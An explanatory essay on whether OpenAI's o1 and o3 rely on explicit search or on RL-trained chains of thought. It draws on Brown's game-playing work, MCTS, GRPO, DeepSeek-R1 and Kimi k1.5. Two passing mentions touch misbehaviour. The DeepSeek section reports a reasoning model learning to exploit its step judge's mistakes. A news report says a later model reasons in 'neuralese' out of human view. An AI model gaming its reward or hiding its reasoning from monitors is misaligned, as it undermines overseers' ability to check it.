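# OpenAI's position that trained chain-of-thought reasoning replaces explicit search

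## Search in poker, Go and Diplomacy, and what Noam Brown drew from it

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (RL) to train o1 to produce its chain of thought. RL makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward.

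The programs that had beaten champions at board games relied on explicit search, a separate, programmed procedure that generates alternatives, scores them and decides which to pursue. OpenAI's staff have said that o1 and its successor o3 are single models with no such procedure attached. This claim is only about how those two models work. It would be a stronger claim to say that no model needs a search program, and stronger still to say that a model needs nothing around it at all.

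Much of the thinking behind o1 goes back to games, particularly to Noam Brown, who built poker programs before joining OpenAI. Game researchers distinguish two ways of choosing a move. A policy maps a situation directly to an action, as a strong player does when moving on instinct. A search first tries out possible moves and replies. This uses test-time compute, meaning computation spent on the decision at hand rather than on earlier training.

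### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

The best-known search of this kind is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and AlphaGo Zero is its cleanest example. Google DeepMind (2017) built this Go program to learn purely by playing against itself, and it beat the version that had defeated a human champion by 100 games to 0. Its neural network takes in a board position and returns a prior probability for each move, which is the policy, and a value, which estimates who will win. The search program calls that network over and over while it grows a tree of possible futures. For every move in the tree it stores three numbers, as lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) set out: the prior P, a visit count N, and an average value Q. One round goes like this:

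1. Select. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N), where c is a constant. It repeats this at each position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. The first term favours moves that have scored well, the second those that look promising but have had few visits.
2. Expand. It adds the new position to the tree, with its legal moves.
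3. Evaluate. The network supplies priors for those moves and a value for the position.
4. Back up. The program carries the value back along the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average.

For example, let c be 1 and let the program choose between two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.6, eight visits and an average of 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.3, one visit and an average of 0.45. A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.90, so the program explores B. If the new position beneath B is worth only 0.25, B's average drops to 0.35 and its score to about 0.67, so the program explores A next. After 1,600 rounds, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program plays the move with the most visits.

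### Poker

Brown took up search late. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he worked on Claudico, a bot for no-limit Texas hold'em. In 2015 it played 80,000 hands against four professionals. His supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, wrote in *The State of Techniques for Solving Large Imperfect-Information Games, Including Poker* that all four were among the world's top ten. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is a forced opening bet), a figure Brown still shows to students in *RL for LLMs* (2026).

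Brown was struck by how much faster the bots acted than the humans. In Stanford's *Strategic Games* lecture, dated 31 January 2023 in the course schedule, he recalled that the team sometimes trained its bots for two months on thousands of processors. During play, the bots acted almost instantly, using a lookup table, while a human in a tough spot might take five minutes.

To measure the value of search, Brown varied the number of "buckets" a bot used in a medium-sized poker game. He likened buckets to the parameters in a model. He plotted their number against exploitability, the amount a strategy would lose to a worst-case opponent. Using a hundred times as many buckets cut exploitability by about half, while adding search cut it by a factor of about seven. Brown extrapolated the no-search results and concluded that a bot without search would have to be about 100,000 times larger to match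 the one with search.

Brown's figures roughly agree with each other. A sevenfold cut is 2.8 halvings, which at a factor of 100 per halving comes to about 400,000. But nobody built the larger bot, so the number assumes that a trend measured over a much smaller range would have continued. It also covers only one measure in one game.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a form of search very different from MCTS, in which the program solves the rest of the game again during play. When an opponent makes a bet that the prepared strategy did not include, the program solves a new subgame containing that bet. This worked far better than the usual approach of treating the bet as if it were a similar one already in the strategy.

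The new bot, Libratus, played four professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. It beat each of them individually and won overall by 15 big blinds per hundred hands. Two years of work separate Libratus from Claudico, so the match can't isolate the effect of search. The controlled comparison in the smaller game is better evidence of that effect. Pluribus, a bot for six-player poker, followed in 2019. It looked only a few moves ahead, whereas Libratus had searched to the end of the game. It cost under $150 to train and ran on 28 CPU cores without GPUs. Brown thought it would have been feasible twenty years earlier if anyone had known how to build it.

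Few people had tried search in poker because it made experiments slow and expensive, and because the annual competition between poker bots limited computation during play. Brown said the main reason was that people guessed search might bring only a tenfold improvement.

### Go, and the 120-point rule

Brown found the same pattern in Go, where players' strength is measured in Elo points and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of the time. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, a 2017 post by the blogger acolyer, reports that the fully trained AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. When it plays the network's first choice without search at test time, its rating drops to around 3,000. Brown put the threshold for superhuman play at about 3,600, so AlphaGo Zero needed search to surpass the best humans.

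The network's Elo rating of 3,000 without search still depended partly on search, because the network had learned from games it played using MCTS. Brown told the Stanford audience that if search had been removed from training as well, the program would never have made real progress.

How much larger would the bare network have to be to catch up? Brown used a rule of thumb: 120 Elo points cost either a doubling of model size and training or a doubling of test-time search. A gap of 2,000 points is then 2,000 / 120 ≈ 16.7 doublings. Seventeen doublings multiply out to about 131,000, which he rounded to 100,000. (The actual gap is nearer 2,200 points, and that would give about 300,000.)

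Brown gave no source for the rule in that lecture, but it matches a result in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), for which Jones trained some 200 AlphaZero-style models on the board game Hex. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points. The slope Jones fitted was a little steeper, at 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 150 per doubling. At that rate, gaining 2,000 points takes 10,000 times as much compute, a tenth of Brown's figure. Small changes in the slope therefore change the multiple greatly, and Jones's slope comes from Hex boards no larger than nine by nine. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros also found that Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, up to the point of perfect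 play. These results don't establish the multiple for Go, but the slope would have to be very different for training alone to close the gap with little extra compute.

Jones also found that, on the largest board, ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search. The multiples are similar, but training starts from a much larger budget, so increasing it tenfold costs far more than increasing the search for one query fifteenfold. The AI researcher Alex Irpan replotted the curve on a linear scale and compared the choice to spending a million dollars on training or one more cent per query.

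### Cicero: a planner that steers a language model

Unlike poker and Go, Diplomacy involves negotiating in language. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues at Meta, 2022) presented Cicero, which combined a small language model with a separate planning program.

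On each turn, one model used the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player would do, and the planner then revised those predictions. Its algorithm, piKL (pronounced "pickle"), looks for moves with high expected value but penalizes those that stray from how humans play. The size of the penalty sets how closely it imitates humans, from not at all at zero to completely at infinity. The planner produced a move for Cicero and a move for the player Cicero was talking to. Cicero turned this pair, called an intent, into text and passed it to the language model, which wrote candidate messages to fit. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical or likely to damage the plan.

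If Cicero planned for England to enter Belgium, its language model would ask France for support, and if it planned to help France into Belgium, the model would offer support instead. According to Brown, this worked because it relieved the language model of strategy, which it was bad at. A bot that only imitated humans was easy to fool. If a player thanked it for agreeing to support an attack, it would tend to support the attack. One early version, about to invade France, announced its hostile intentions and asked for a croissant. That episode led to the value filter, which estimated how the other players would react to each message and dropped those that would spoil Cicero's own move.

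Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and, according to Brown, ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. In Cicero, a program outside the language model made the decisions and the language model put them into words, which is nearly the reverse of what OpenAI would later describe.

### From three games to a general method

Brown argued that extra computation at the moment of decision helps enormously. Looking back in June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he estimated that it was equivalent to making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. But each known method of using that computation suited only its own kind of game. MCTS worked in Go, where both players see the whole board, but not in poker. The poker methods depended on there being few hidden possibilities. A two-card hand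 can take 1,326 forms, while the 40 concealed pieces in Stratego can take close to 40 factorial, and there the methods break down. Brown called even Cicero's planning a bit domain-specific. Language models, by contrast, could take on almost any subject but used very little computation on each answer. He concluded that somebody needed to find a general way to use more, and he told the company Imbue in *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that whoever did so could "unlock a lot of potential".

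This argument is a persuasive reason to do the research, but it doesn't establish that a general method exists or that one would help as much as search does in Go. The rules of Go define the legal moves, the exact position that follows each one, and who wins. No such rules exist when a language model is asked why a company failed. A "move" could be any sentence, and there is no set way to determine a winner. Irpan made this objection after o1's release, arguing that Hex is an ideal case with a known objective and that the exchange rate is probably several orders of magnitude worse on messier problems. Irpan still thought the potential savings were large enough that any lab should check.

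Brown made a similar distinction in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from shortly after the launch, where he contrasted solving a Sudoku with naming the capital of Bhutan. More attempts help with a Sudoku because a correct solution is hard to find but easy to recognise. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan won't come up with it even after two years of thought. He has also said that a model must reach a certain level before thinking helps it at all, and that OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, would have got almost no benefit from it.

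*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from tasks less tidy than board games. It tested four AI agents on fourteen open-ended problems, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per session. It compared them with blind repetition, which means making several independent attempts and keeping the best. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, the overall best is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the first side wins with odds of n to m. Those odds correspond to an Elo gap of 400 · log₁₀(n/m), or about 120 points each time the first side doubles its attempts.

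This matches Brown's rule of thumb exactly. Jones had noticed the coincidence too, and wondered whether Hex might come down to who draws the best strategy from a pool. A gain of 120 points per doubling is therefore not evidence of clever search, since choosing the best of many random attempts with a reliable judge produces the same gain. Several of the agents beat that rate at first, but in the pooled results all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. The strongest human contestants in a set of programming contests kept improving for days, and faster than the agents. Extra thinking therefore helps outside games, though with diminishing returns for these agents. All fourteen problems had an automatic scorer, so the results don't test the harder case where nobody can say which attempt is best.

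Brown told Latent Space that Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, is an "existence proof" that reasoning models can succeed at tasks without an easily checked measure of success. It is fair evidence that they can do useful work on such tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the reports' quality comes from the extra thinking, which is what the poker and Go comparisons measured.

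### What Brown meant by search

In the Stanford lecture, Brown defined search broadly, as "the ability to scale the amount of computation to get better performance", so his argument was not specifically a case for building tree search into language models. When someone asked whether a search circuit inside a neural network would count, or only a hand-written algorithm, he declined to say, because nobody yet had a general method. Later he said that chain of thought was doing something similar to search, because it let a model use extra computation on a question. But he did not think it was enough, and his goal was a general method better than both MCTS and "things like chain of thought".

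Under that definition, o1 searches however it works internally, but it may not search at all under the narrower definition of explicit search. Brown's talks on the power of search are consistent with either design, so using them as evidence of a hidden tree search in o1 requires first showing that he meant the narrower sense.

Brown had also expected the general method to take a long time. He told Latent Space that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked him over a meal in late 2021 when he expected artificial general intelligence. Brown said it was quite far off, because language models would first need a general way to reason. Sutskever agreed that they would, but thought that "maybe it's not that hard". Brown didn't know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on RL for this purpose. He now says he was "convinced incorrectly". Brown is the only source for this story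 and told it more than three years later, but it is somewhat more credible because it shows that he was wrong.

Brown said in the same interview that by October or November 2023 he was convinced OpenAI had found the method. On 23 May 2024 he gave a talk at the University of Washington, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI* (Brown, 2024). His abstract credits search and planning algorithms with a key role in poker, Go and Diplomacy, and promises only "potential future applications" to machine learning more broadly. In the talk he also cited Jones's Hex results. The university's notice said the talk would not be recorded, but a recording appeared in September, after o1's release, and Irpan passes on the guess that Brown or OpenAI had asked for a delay. If Brown's dates are right, he was making the case for a general method about half a year after he came to believe OpenAI had one.

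## What OpenAI says o1 and o3 are

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. In the launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI says a large-scale RL algorithm teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. It says o1 learns through this training to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when it gets stuck. OpenAI didn't mention a search program inside o1, but it didn't rule one out.

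The post's best-known figure is a pair of scatter plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt at each. One plot shows accuracy against training compute and the other against test-time compute, and accuracy rises fairly smoothly in both. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires several times more compute than the last, much as in Brown's games.

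The second plot made many readers think of search. AlphaGo Zero spends more compute on a move by running more rounds of MCTS, and OpenAI didn't explain how it had varied the compute for o1. It wrote that it ran most tests at "the maximal test-time compute setting", which implies that the compute was adjustable. The setting could control the number of branches in a search, or just how long the model writes.

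### "Model" and "not a system"

OpenAI was more direct in an online question session for developers soon after the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, reported in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, that OpenAI called o1 a "model" and "not a system".

The second half of that answer, "not a system", matters more because AlphaGo Zero also had just one neural network, and the search was in the program that called it. The phrase seems to exclude such a program, though OpenAI didn't define "system". It can't describe the whole product, because a separate model writes the summaries of o1's reasoning that ChatGPT users see. It most naturally means that nothing besides the model takes part in producing o1's answer.

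Ahmed El-Kishky, an OpenAI researcher, described what happens instead in a talk on 3 October 2024. The talk had the same title as OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). When an audience member asked what it means, technically, for a model to think, El-Kishky answered that the model takes its time, "exploring within the context itself". The context is the text a model can draw on as it writes, including the user's question and everything the model has written so far.

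His main example was a cipher. OpenAI gave o1 a line of scrambled letters with its solution, then asked it to decode a second line. In its chain of thought, o1 counted letters, tried anagrams and simple substitutions, and dropped each idea when it failed. Eventually it averaged the alphabet positions of neighbouring letters. O and Y, for instance, are letters 15 and 25, which average to 20, the position of T. The rule fitted the known solution, so o1 applied it to the second line.

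This is implicit search, in which the model tries, checks and abandons alternatives in its own text, with no outside program directing it. A tree search can return to an earlier position and continue as if the bad branch had never existed, whereas o1 can't delete anything. Its failed anagrams stay in the context, so later attempts can use them, but every failed attempt also uses up some of the available length.

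### How the training works

At the same event, El-Kishky's colleague Giambattista Parascandolo explained why OpenAI turned to RL. In 2021 he had asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags and then 17 more, each weighing 7 kilos. GPT-3 answered 46. When he told it to think first, it worked through the steps and reached 322. But this kind of prompting was unreliable, and GPT-3 couldn't sustain the reasoning for long. Training on human examples was also difficult, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. The alternative was to use RL to let the model develop its own way of reasoning through trial and error.

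OpenAI has not published the algorithm it used. Published methods of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. Take a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem.
2. Have the model write several chains of thought, each ending in an answer. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. Check the final answers. In the simplest version, a correct one earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. This is an outcome reward, since it ignores the steps in between.
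4. Adjust the model so that the tokens in successful chains become more likely and those in failed chains less likely.
5. Repeat with many other questions.

The general objective is to maximise the expected reward, which Liu, in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, gives in notes on a lecture by Brown. With the chain of thought and the answer written separately, it is:

maximise over θ: E[R(x, a)], where (z, a) ∼ π_θ(· | x)

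Here x is the question, z the chain of thought, a the answer and R the reward. π_θ is the model with parameters θ, and E is the average over questions and over the chains and answers the model might write. With an outcome reward, z affects R only through the answer it leads to, so the objective doesn't specify what a good chain looks like.

Training also requires a way to judge each attempt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published, compares the model's attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the attempt's "advantage". Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

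If the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight were correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

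In the basic version, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, which suggests how a habit like backtracking could arise without anyone programming it. Suppose one of the two correct attempts goes wrong halfway, continues with "wait, this is wrong" and starts again. Those words get +1.73, like the rest of the chain. If attempts containing them succeed more often than others over many thousands of questions, the model will write them more often. The method is crude because a pointless digression in a correct attempt gets the same boost. Liu notes that longer chains can also waste compute or rationalise a wrong answer.

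Brown teaches GRPO directly after o1 and o3 in his 2026 slides, and his example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with 16 attempts per question. That shows he considers GRPO a good illustration of the idea, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI used it.

None of this settles whether OpenAI used tree search during training, which is a separate question from whether o1 searches when it answers. A developer could run MCTS over reasoning steps, keep the best chains it finds and train a model to write chains like them in one go. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), an outside plan for reproducing o1, includes search as one of its four components and MCTS as one of the options. A reader of Lambert's newsletter suggested sampling several answers instead, then building a chain that begins with a bad one and pivots to the best. A model trained in either way would still fit the description of a "model" and "not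 a system" when people used it.

### Backtracking that nobody designed

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve its models at maths, described the turning point. His team had built several bespoke maths systems. Then a model trained with the new method, "with a bunch of fixes and changes and whatnot", scored higher on their maths tests than any of them. Its chains of thought also read differently, because when the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and take a step back. Lightman had waited a long time to see this and had come to doubt that he would, since a language model only predicts the next token.

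Brown gives a similar account. The researchers had discussed at length how to make a model backtrack, notice mistakes or try other approaches. They then tried simply having it think for longer, at least as a baseline, and these abilities appeared "almost emergently".

Two people who were there tell much the same story, and it fits the way outcome rewards work. But they told it together, to promote a product, and OpenAI hasn't published the comparison. Lightman didn't say what the bespoke systems were, whether any of them used tree search, or how much compute each received, so his story doesn't show that RL beat tree search inside OpenAI. Given the "fixes and changes", it's also unclear how much of the behaviour came from longer thinking alone.

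### o3 and the models after it

In the system card for the full o1, a safety document dated 5 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) called o1 a "large language model family" trained with RL to perform complex reasoning. When the company announced o3 about two weeks later, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese put it most plainly, writing that o1 "is 'just' a LLM trained with reinforcement learning" and that o3 came from scaling up RL further.

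McAleese's statement is firmer about o1 than about o3. He said o1 is "just" a language model, but for o3 he only named the source of the improvement, which doesn't quite rule out other changes. Some outsiders guessed at the time that o3 ran an AlphaZero-style search. The obvious reading of his statement is still that o3 is the same kind of thing as o1, with more training.

OpenAI (2025) partly confirmed that reading when it released o3 on 16 April 2025. The company reported that it had increased both training compute and test-time reasoning by another order of magnitude, and that performance was still improving. It had also used RL to train o3 to use tools, including web search and Python, and to judge when to use them. The previous October, when someone asked El-Kishky whether the team had tried tools for checking a model's own work, he had said only that tools were "on the horizon".

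Trained tool use complicates the claim that o3 involves no explicit search. Given a counting problem, a model with Python can write a short script that generates and tests every possibility. That script is a separate search procedure. AlphaGo's search program called the network, whereas o3 decides whether to write a search program, runs it and reads the result. It is therefore safer to say that no search program directs o3 than to say that o3 never uses one.

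OpenAI's wording has barely changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, again describes models trained with RL to produce a long chain of thought before answering. It says they learn through training to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes", exactly the words in the o1 card. This is weak evidence that OpenAI still uses the same basic approach, because the passage covers its reasoning models in general and companies often copy such text from one document to the next. The passage doesn't mention search.

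Some of the reasoning may since have moved out of the written chain of thought. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that Astra does more of its thinking out of human view, and contrasted written reasoning with "neuralese", a denser internal code. If that is right, the written chain is a less complete record of how Astra reaches an answer than it was for o1. This change wouldn't bring back explicit search, because computation inside the network is still not a separate program.

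### What outsiders could check

OpenAI shows users a summary of o1's reasoning, not the chain itself. In the launch post, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor an unaltered chain for signs of trouble. Brown compared the decision to keeping a model's weights private. Outsiders therefore had to infer how o1 works from a few published chains, its prices and its response times.

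Lambert first concluded from such clues that o1 was searching. The test-time plot suggested to him that OpenAI could increase the depth or width of a search. The published chains rambled and doubled back in a way he didn't expect from an ordinary language model. o1-preview also cost $60 per million output tokens, although he doubted that it was larger than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. He guessed that o1 generated several candidates for each reasoning step, rated them and continued from the best. To reconcile this with OpenAI's description of o1 as "one model", he supposed that the same network both wrote and rated the candidates.

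By December 2024 he had changed his mind, after a lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush prompted him to rethink. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that o1 could be one long chain of thought, trained mainly on outcome rewards, with no tree search in training or in use.

Lambert also found a way to draw the test-time plot without any search. His method is to ask the model each exam question many times, sort the answers, which vary in length, into bins by the number of tokens used, and plot the accuracy in each bin. Every bin needs enough answers to every question, because otherwise the bins for long answers would contain mostly hard questions. OpenAI may have drawn the plot differently, since the "maximal test-time compute setting" suggests that the company had some direct control over length or effort. Lambert expected OpenAI to develop such control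 eventually.

One experiment supported his new view. He had helped train an open model, Tulu 3, using rewards for final answers only. When the team kept training well past the useful point, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. So rewarding only final answers can produce the kind of text that had made o1 look like a search system, although Tulu 3 didn't stay coherent across a wide range of tasks.

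Another outside analysis, *o1 a technical primer*, also interprets o1 as implicit search in a chain of thought and draws on Rush's reconstruction from the launch post. Their agreement adds little evidence, because both rely largely on the same few paragraphs from OpenAI.

One early user took measurements instead, using the reasoning token counts that OpenAI's API reports for billing. The user asked o1 which is larger, 9.11 or 9.8, and plotted the number of reasoning tokens against the time each answer took. The plot was roughly a straight line. The user argued that a search exploring many branches at once would use many more tokens with little extra delay, so the line suggested a single chain.

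The result fits OpenAI's account but does not rule out every kind of search. If o1 always explored four branches at once, it would produce four times as many tokens in a given time, and the plot would be a steeper straight line. Detecting this would require knowing how fast the model generates tokens without branching. A search that explored one branch after another would also produce a straight line. The user conceded that OpenAI might not count tokens from discarded branches. A large search would also be unlikely on a problem as simple as comparing two decimals.

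The published chains have a similar weakness. If a program generated several chains and kept only the best, the result would look like a single chain. The long dead ends in the cipher example are some evidence against a program that prunes bad branches, since it would have had little reason to keep them, but OpenAI chose which examples to publish. While the full chains and the serving code remain private, outside evidence can show that a single chain is enough to explain what people see, but it can't rule out that something else is running.

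The case therefore rests mostly on what OpenAI's staff have said. For o1, their statements are fairly good evidence, because several people described the same design on separate occasions, and it would be odd to tell developers that o1 is "not a system" if a search program were choosing its reasoning steps.

### What the staff did not claim

None of these statements means that search is never needed. Lightman's story about the bespoke systems comes closest, but it concerns one subject and an unpublished comparison. Brown praised o1's way of thinking as more general than MCTS, but adding a specialised method can still improve a general one.

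The researchers didn't rule out additions either. When someone at the October talk asked about formal verification, in which software checks a proof, Parascandolo replied that "eventually we will include everything". o1's best AIME score in the launch post already relied on something outside the model, a scoring function that ranked 1,000 of o1's answers to each problem.

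## Whether one chain of thought can do the work of a search tree

A chain of thought can contain the same parts as a tree search. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, match most of them up by treating each partial line of reasoning as a node in a tree:

| In a tree search | In a chain of thought |
| --- | --- |
| A state, such as a board position | The problem plus the steps the model still accepts |
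| A proposed step, such as a move | The next calculation or claim the model writes |
| A judgement of promise, such as AlphaGo Zero's value | A remark like "this can't work", or an unwritten shift towards other steps |
| A return to an earlier point | Words like "back to the original numbers", then a different step |

A chain of thought contains implicit search if, at least once, the model drops a line of reasoning and continues from an earlier state with a different step, so a long derivation that never backtracks isn't a search.

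A chain of thought does not match a search tree exactly. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) notes that there is no unique way to divide text into "thoughts", so two readers could count different numbers of branches in one chain.

### One puzzle, solved both ways

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains Tree of Thoughts using the puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, with each used once. Tree of Thoughts is a program that runs an explicit search over a language model's reasoning. It prompts the model for a few possible next steps, has it rate each resulting state as sure, maybe or impossible, and expands the highest-rated states.

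Here a state is the set of numbers still available. Each step applies one of four operations to a pair of numbers, with six pairs to choose from at the first step, three at the second and one at the third, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. Suppose the model proposes 9 + 13 = 22 and 13 − 9 = 4. The first leaves 4, 10 and 22, which can't make 24, so a correct rating removes it. The second leaves 4, 4 and 10, which can make 24, since 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24.

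A model writing a single chain might also begin with 9 + 13 = 22. To reach 24, it then needs to make 2 from 4 and 10, but it finds only 14, 6, 40 and 2.5, so it abandons 22. It can still use the 6 from this failed branch, because 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24.

A standard tree search would have discarded that 6, since a failed branch passes back only a score. A programmer could add a rule for sharing results between branches, but would have to think of it in advance. The chain of thought also doesn't need a separately programmed scoring rule, because the model evaluates its own progress as it writes.

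The disadvantage is that nothing keeps track of the 1,152 paths. The model may skip some and try others twice, whereas a program can check them all and prove that a puzzle has no solution. Failed attempts also fill the context, and the model writes one token at a time, while a program can explore branches in parallel. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that explicit search can concentrate computation on promising branches and leaves a record of what it pruned, but warns that it doesn't guarantee recovery from an error. If the model wrongly rates 4, 4 and 10 as impossible, Tree of Thoughts loses the solution too.

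### What theory says

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing intermediate steps lets it compute for longer and use its earlier results. In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that idealised transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if the number of steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Such a transformer could therefore carry out a search program by writing out its steps, given enough of them. But the proof shows only that suitable networks exist, and training may not find them.

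Wolf and colleagues ask when a chain of thought that keeps its failures in context beats independent attempts. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps with two options at each, and the model picks the right one half the time. An independent attempt succeeds about once in a million. Now suppose that after each failure the model identifies its first wrong step and never repeats it. Only 20 wrong steps branch directly off the correct path, so the model succeeds by the 21st attempt.

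A similar result can be proved under weaker assumptions. The model only needs some minimum chance of spotting the first error after making it several times, and flagging a step only needs to make the model less likely to repeat it. The number of attempts needed then grows polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas with independent sampling it grows exponentially.

The advantage disappears if the model detects only late mistakes. If it flags errors only in the last 10 of the 20 steps until it has eliminated them all, its chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for about the first thousand attempts.

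The proof also assumes that the model never resumes from a line it has already rejected. A tree-search program can guarantee this by deleting the branch. Real models do go back to rejected lines, and Wolf and colleagues found that such loops caused many of the failed chains they examined. They also measured how self-corrections changed a small reasoning model's chance of solving AIME problems. In successful chains, most made little difference, some lowered the chance, and a few raised it a lot. The theory explains how one chain could match a tree search, but current models meet its conditions only some of the time.

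### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), later published in *Nature*, provides the clearest public evidence that outcome rewards can produce implicit search. To create R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained a base model, which had only learned to predict text, by rewarding correct final answers and a simple output format. It gave the model no worked examples of reasoning. Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer, it began to check its work and try alternatives, and its use of "wait" rose suddenly. The final R1, whose further training included worked examples, reached 79.8%.

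To test whether the base model was copying o1-style reasoning from the web, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. That is far below R1-Zero's score, but the improvement makes pure copying an unlikely explanation. Model size seems to matter more. In other early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer, and DeepSeek saw large gains only in models with at least 32 billion.

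DeepSeek had also tried MCTS. It prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps, searched over them with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the solutions it found. The plan was to repeat this cycle, as AlphaGo Zero had done with self-play. DeepSeek gives two reasons why it didn't scale:

- Text offers vastly more continuations than a board game. DeepSeek capped the number of branches at each state, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line.
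- The value model guides every step, and judging half-finished reasoning is hard to learn. Without steady improvement in the value model, the cycle stalled.

Rewarding individual steps failed for related reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step, and harder to tell whether one was correct. When a trained model judged the steps, the reasoning model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

These are good explanations of one team's failure, but as DeepSeek itself cautions, they don't show that the methods can't work. DeepSeek also accepts that MCTS can improve answers at test time when it has a good value model. To show that MCTS is inferior, researchers would have to compare it with plain RL using the same base model, problems, compute and care in tuning. They would have to find that RL kept winning as compute increased, even when MCTS had a better value model.

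*DeepSearch* (2025) is evidence in the other direction. It built MCTS into RL training and averaged 62.95% on a set of maths benchmarks, a record for models with 1.5 billion parameters, while using 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. So MCTS can work in training at that scale, but it might not have helped a model as large as R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek settled on a single chain of thought after trying alternatives. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes the case for this approach directly. The paper argues that a search tree is a record of steps and feedback, and that a model can write such a record as one sequence. The number of tokens then takes the place of the search budget.

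The Kimi k1.5 paper also explains why training left out a value network. A value network would penalize a mistaken step even if the model went on to notice the mistake and reach the right answer, but the model needs practice in recovering from such steps. This is a reasonable argument for training on final answers, though it doesn't rule out using a value network to choose between answers after training. Kimi k1.5 is weaker evidence than R1-Zero that search emerges without being taught, because its training began with examples of long reasoning.

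### Controlled comparisons

Neither company compared a written chain with other kinds of search under equal conditions. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared written backtracking with independent attempts under such conditions, using tiny models trained from scratch. The tasks were Sudoku and CountDown, a game like the 24 puzzle but with varying targets.

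For each game, the researchers trained two models. The backtracking model learned from transcripts of depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. The direct model saw only the correct path from each transcript. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long chain, while the direct model made many short attempts and counted as successful if any of them was right. The researchers compared the models' accuracy on 200 new problems, using equal amounts of compute.

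The direct model did better on CountDown, while the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute this largely to the depth of the search tree. CountDown takes three steps, so independent attempts have a fair chance of getting every step right. Their Sudoku boards have about 60 empty cells, so an early mistake ruins a long solution. This fits Wolf and colleagues' theory that the benefit of learning from failures grows with the length of the solution.

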